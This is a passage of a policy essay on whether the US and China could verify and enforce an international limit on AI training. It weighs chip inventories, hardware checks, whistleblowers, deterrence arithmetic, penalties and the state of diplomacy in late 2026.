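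Accusations against particular Chinese companies are harder to judge. In February 2026 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow China to buy. The official would not say how the government knew. China's embassy in Washington complained in general terms about politicising trade and technology, and neither confirmed nor denied the charge. Even if the accusation is true, it would show a breach of American export law, not of any promise by China. But the exchange resembles the early years of the 9M729 dispute, when the United States kept its evidence secret and Russia did not address the substance of the accusation.

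Scher and colleagues expect that, under a treaty, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. American intelligence agencies have classified computing centres, and China has a reason to doubt that the United States would declare them all, because it has left biodefence work undeclared in the past.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described in 2023: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and AI changes much faster.

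Company involvement makes a government's denial harder to interpret. The state ran both the Soviet biological weapons programme and Russia's 9M729 missile project, so leaders could find out what was happening. A company might exceed an AI limit without telling its government, or with help from local officials who wanted the investment. The government's denial could be honest but wrong, and a government that had known all along could easily claim it hadn't.

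An AI model is easier to hide after training than during it. Training a frontier model now takes buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, although Fujimoto and Benz write that advances occur in "small laboratories and computing clusters". Once trained, even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on a portable drive. American inspectors could watch Soviet crews destroy SS-20 missiles and count the wreckage, but a government that deleted every copy of a forbidden model could not prove that it had done so.

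The timing of a violation matters much more for AI than it did for most weapons. The Soviet Union could undo the Krasnoyarsk violation by demolishing the radar. But if a state finishes training a forbidden model, the other parties may never be sure that it has returned to compliance, and they would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run the model.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons from a warhead, which experts on both sides can check. No comparable measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. Researchers can test a model, but they may disagree about what the results mean, and a model that fails a test today may pass it after more training or with better instructions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion would also be hard to copy, because one general model can help with medicine,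 software and weapons.

A small violation could also matter more than a few hidden warheads would have under New START. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. If they are right, an AI agreement would have almost none of the room for error that let the ABM Treaty survive the Krasnoyarsk radar. Governments that think this fear is exaggerated could tolerate more cheating, but would also have less reason to accept limits as strict as the draft's.

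## Whether cheating on an AI limit could be detected and punished

Researchers have proposed several ways to check whether a state is complying with an AI limit, but a determined government could probably get around most of the technical ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six "layers" of verification, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people who know what is going on. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, so it doesn't address the small clusters that the MIRI draft would also restrict.

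Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips did only what their owner reported, and that the owner had no undeclared chips. The table adds a seventh method, the chip inventory, from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it would catch | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory with inspections | Declared chips that disappear, new chips that leave the factory untracked | Chips that a state hid before the count | Usable now, if governments allow access |
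| Security features in chips | False reports of a chip's work or location | Older chips, features that a state has broken | Basic versions on sale, state-proof versions need research |
| Network taps | Work that differs from the declared work | Chips without a tap | Devices need design and testing |
| Power sensors and recomputation | Faked or incomplete logs | Small gaps, code written to fool the check | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
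| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Usable soon |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't match | People who lie well | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and messages | Whatever the agencies fail to notice | Exists |

Baker and colleagues give all three methods that rely on people an effectiveness rating of "unclear". They expect states to be able to circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

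### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced chips, while a state could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Inspectors would first count the existing chips, using owners' declarations and site visits, and then install cameras to make sure no chips were removed.

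A small error in the first count could leave enough chips uncounted to break the limit. By MIRI's figures, 32 H100 chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and its inventory is 99% complete. If the owner could link the 10,000 missing chips efficiently, they would reach the limit in about 28 hours. In a year they could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the limit. They could not reach 10²⁷ in that time, so the same inventory would be good enough to enforce a limit at that level. A strict limit therefore needs a far more complete count than a loose one.

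### Checking what the chips do

Some chips already have security features that could support verification, such as a secure mode that runs only approved code. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could use another device to answer while the chip worked elsewhere.

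The owner also has to trust whoever made the chip. China and the United States would each have reason to fear a hidden function in a chip designed in the other country. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this method.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of that problem, because both sides could examine them before installation. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange and checks it against the declared work. A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it works with, and its casing could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing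 chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable network taps still had to be found or built.

Recomputation works more like an audit. A data centre logs every job its chips perform, and a verifier reruns a random sample. If 5% of the logged jobs were false, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. However, a cheat could write code that passes the check while doing something else, and identical chips don't always give identical results. The verifier also needs computers that both governments trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

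Rerunning logged jobs can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log. To detect one, inspectors would compare the logged work with the total the chips could have done, which they could estimate from power use. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a secret run would need only 0.3% of the chips' time to reach 10²⁴ operations in a year, so inspectors enforcing a limit at that level would have to account for more than 99.7% of the chips' time. Under a limit of 10²⁶, up to 32% could go unexplained.

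Inspectors could instead make forbidden work physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about three months, so enforcing the MIRI draft's limit would require smaller groups or extra checks.

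### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the cautious view. If 180 to 500 people knew its full purpose, it produced one decisive defection in roughly 3,000 to 9,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 fully informed staff would face a 2–6% chance of exposure each year. This estimate rests on one defection, and Soviet scientists couldn't travel freely or expect a reward for defecting. Rewards and safe ways to report might raise the rate several times over, especially among engineers with friends and job offers abroad. They would probably work better in the United States than in China, where exposing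 a state secret is riskier.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but often can't publish what they find. Years of US secrecy about the 9M729 missile made it easier for Russia to deny that the missile violated the INF Treaty. Secrecy could cause the same problem for an accusation about a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, so one might catch a violation that another missed. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the six would catch it. But a state that hid a stock of older chips might escape all three technical layers, because nobody can attach a device to a chip they haven't found. The chance that at least one of the other three would catch it would then be 66%. Baker and colleagues intend every layer to help find undeclared computing, but this would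 take years of tracking new chips while the old ones wore out.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Verification could also fail because, as Coe and Vaynman showed, states refuse inspections that expose their other secrets. Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. To check the declarations, each side would want data on chips, network traffic and workloads. The data could also reveal how fast the other side can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how its best laboratories organise their research.

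AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more from the same data. A rival might use it to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports, or how reliable a country's computers are from records of broken chips. A government that shares data today also has to consider what a rival could infer from it with future AI systems.

Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying.

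His remedy is "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and who they shared it with. The warhead covers used in New START inspections were a crude version of this. The earlier dispute over Russian covers under START shows that filtering can also hide too much.

A more optimistic article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that both sides can inspect a computer program line by line and confirm that it reports only the agreed facts. Nobody can check a human inspector this way. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such a program on private data from several organisations.

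The demonstration answers part of Daley's objection, but its participants wanted it to succeed. A government trying to cheat could feed false data into a program that works correctly, and one trying to spy could attack the computer that runs it. Daley says that whether filtering would work against a hostile state is conjecture. The circle he describes isn't inevitable, though, because INF negotiators found a sensor that revealed less than a search would have.

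### Old lags and new models

In the nine earlier cases with known dates, detection alone took a median of about a year and a half, and AI can change a lot in that time.

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of work for a skilled person. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold in a year. If a rival took a year to discover a violation, a system that could handle 16-hour tasks when the violation began could handle 128-hour tasks, about three working weeks, by the time the rival found out.

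| Lag | Comparison with earlier violations | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Shorter than the median detection time | 8x | 2x |
| 1.5 years | Median time to detect | 23x | 2.8x |
| 3 years | Median time from detection to outcome | 512x | 8x |
| 5 years | Median time from start to outcome | about 33,000x | 32x |

The larger numbers are calculations rather than forecasts. METR, which produces the best-known version of the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. A state cheating in secret would have fewer chips and researchers than today's companies, so the last column may be closer to what it could achieve. Even then, a response that took five years would come much too late.

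Inspection rules would have to change quickly too. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also expect trouble hiring inspectors, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

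### Whether a penalty would deter

Under the deterrence condition, a state can no longer expect to gain from cheating once p × q, the chance of detection times the chance of punishment, reaches G/(G + L). This assumes that a state punished for cheating also loses what it gained.

That assumption fails for a finished AI model, because the cheating state can copy the model and keep it. If punishment comes after training, the expected payoff from cheating is G − pqL, so pq must be at least G/L to deter cheating.

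Suppose that p is 0.7 with the verification layers in place. Governments acted in six of the nine earlier cases, so we set q at two-thirds, which is generous because acting didn't always mean punishing. With these values, p × q is about 0.47. The loss from punishment, L, is 10 in the table.

| Gain from cheating (G) | p × q needed if punishment comes before the model is finished | p × q needed if it comes afterwards |
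|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.67 | No value is enough |

Only the top figure in the middle column is below 0.47. On these assumptions, the agreement deters only a state that expects a modest gain, and only if the others catch and punish it during training. If the gain is 20, tripling the penalty to 30 lowers the required value to 0.40, but the others would still have to act during training to deter cheating. Daley likewise writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model.

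The result depends most on G, and governments disagree about it. A leader who expects rivals to catch up within months has little to gain from a secret run, while one who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world has an enormous incentive to cheat. The MIRI researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that agreed would put G below zero and would not need the threat of punishment to comply, but it might still cheat if it thought a rival was about to build superintelligence anyway.

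### Penalties for breaking an AI agreement

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues relies mostly on familiar penalties. The coalition would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, and could use economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would "disrupt" dangerous AI development. The United States and China could probably make such threats credible against a small country. But disruption between the two could mean sabotage or an attack on a nuclear power, and each would have to expect retaliation.

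For the two leading powers, the most believable penalty is that if one cheated, the other would start training again. Its chips would still be in monitored data centres, so it could restart much faster than most countries could rebuild a scrapped missile force. But Iklé's objection applies, because catching up only restores the balance, and the cheater would have had a head start.

Daley prefers graduated penalties that the parties agree on in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Small penalties are easier to impose, and automatic ones would be harder to postpone during a trade negotiation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments have avoided requesting challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful friend.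 The automatic rule would still need safeguards against false alarms, and the United States and China would have to agree to be bound by it.

Hardware could make punishment faster still. A FlexHEG processor that controls which chips work together could in principle shut down a training run. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. Few governments would install hardware that a rival could shut down alone, but a shutdown wouldn't work as a penalty if it needed the violator's consent.

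Export controls give the United States some leverage over China, though perhaps less each year. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right about both, cutting off chips would still hurt China now, but would hurt it less as Chinese factories improved.

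### The case against an agreement

Some critics think even trying to limit AI by treaty would be dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party helped Chinese companies ignore it. They think China wants limits because it is behind, and could use a pause to catch up. They compare China with Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union, and recommend that the United States deny its rivals the technology and develop AI as fast as possible.

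The argument about different political systems has some force. Journalists exposed American biodefence projects after about four years, while the much larger Soviet programme stayed hidden for about 18. Scher and colleagues also concede that their draft would give up the American lead in AI, so a government that believes in winning the race has a reason to refuse it.

But the article exaggerates the contrast. Dodge and Hochberg write that American institutions ruled out any form of cheating, yet the United States built overweight carriers in the 1920s and did undeclared biodefence work. They also call Soviet and Russian compliance "extremely poor" without giving weight to the missiles Moscow destroyed under the INF Treaty or the New START limits it largely kept. Their main evidence that China intends to cheat on an AI treaty is its conduct in trade agreements, which is grounds for suspicion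 but doesn't show what China would do under inspection.

They add that verification is impossible because AI models are proprietary, but inspectors may be able to count chips or check how long the chips ran without seeing a model. The better objection is that governments can't yet rely on these methods, because they are unfinished and nobody has built the devices they need.

Dodge and Hochberg don't weigh the drawbacks of their own policy. Denying chips to China may slow its AI development, but it gives China no reason to limit what it does with the chips it has or to let anyone inspect how it uses them.

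### How far the nuclear comparison helps

Milder critics accept the need for rules but distrust the comparison with nuclear weapons. The comparison is common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on it. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), Kahn and Horowitz argue that basing AI policy on the nuclear case is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology.

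The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda criticised the nuclear analogy for AI in a Foreign Affairs essay with Chris LaRoche. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon still find the analogy useful in some areas, including verification, but they complain that AI researchers confuse two tasks. The IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, while arms control inspectors check that rivals are keeping an agreement with each other. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need the second kind of verification first, even if its inspectors used the same kinds of cameras and seals as the IAEA.

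Panda and McKeon mainly warn that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Supporters of AI verification sometimes imply the reverse. For example, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) credits verification technology with making extraordinary nuclear cooperation possible. This gets part of the history backwards, because cameras and sensors couldn't enter Soviet bases until Soviet leaders allowed them in.

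The supporters' practical proposal, to begin technical work before an agreement looks likely, is still sensible. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Panda and McKeon also want to start early, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Daley suggests joint tests of what each verification system can detect and what information it leaks. He cites as a precedent a group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods that the test ban treaty later used, but warns that the work on AI can't take that long.

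### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed on any limit that anyone could verify. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks in September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said afterwards that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November". A Taiwanese newspaper report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave the date as 27 November. Public reports do not make clear whether the two sides met that day.

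The dialogue's plans to share testing methods and report serious incidents could help prepare for a limit. If each side learned how the other tests models, they might later agree on what counts as a dangerous result. But neither step requires a government to reveal how many chips it has.

The understanding on military AI from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November is also hard to verify, because a system that waits for a human order can look identical from outside to one that doesn't. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then spoke of "major military actions", a much smaller category. The governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

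Rules inside the United States are voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord creates no legal duty and gives China no right to see the results. Auditors could still gain experience that international inspectors would need. But VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an international inspectorate.

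Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still had to settle import duties and the future of a trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
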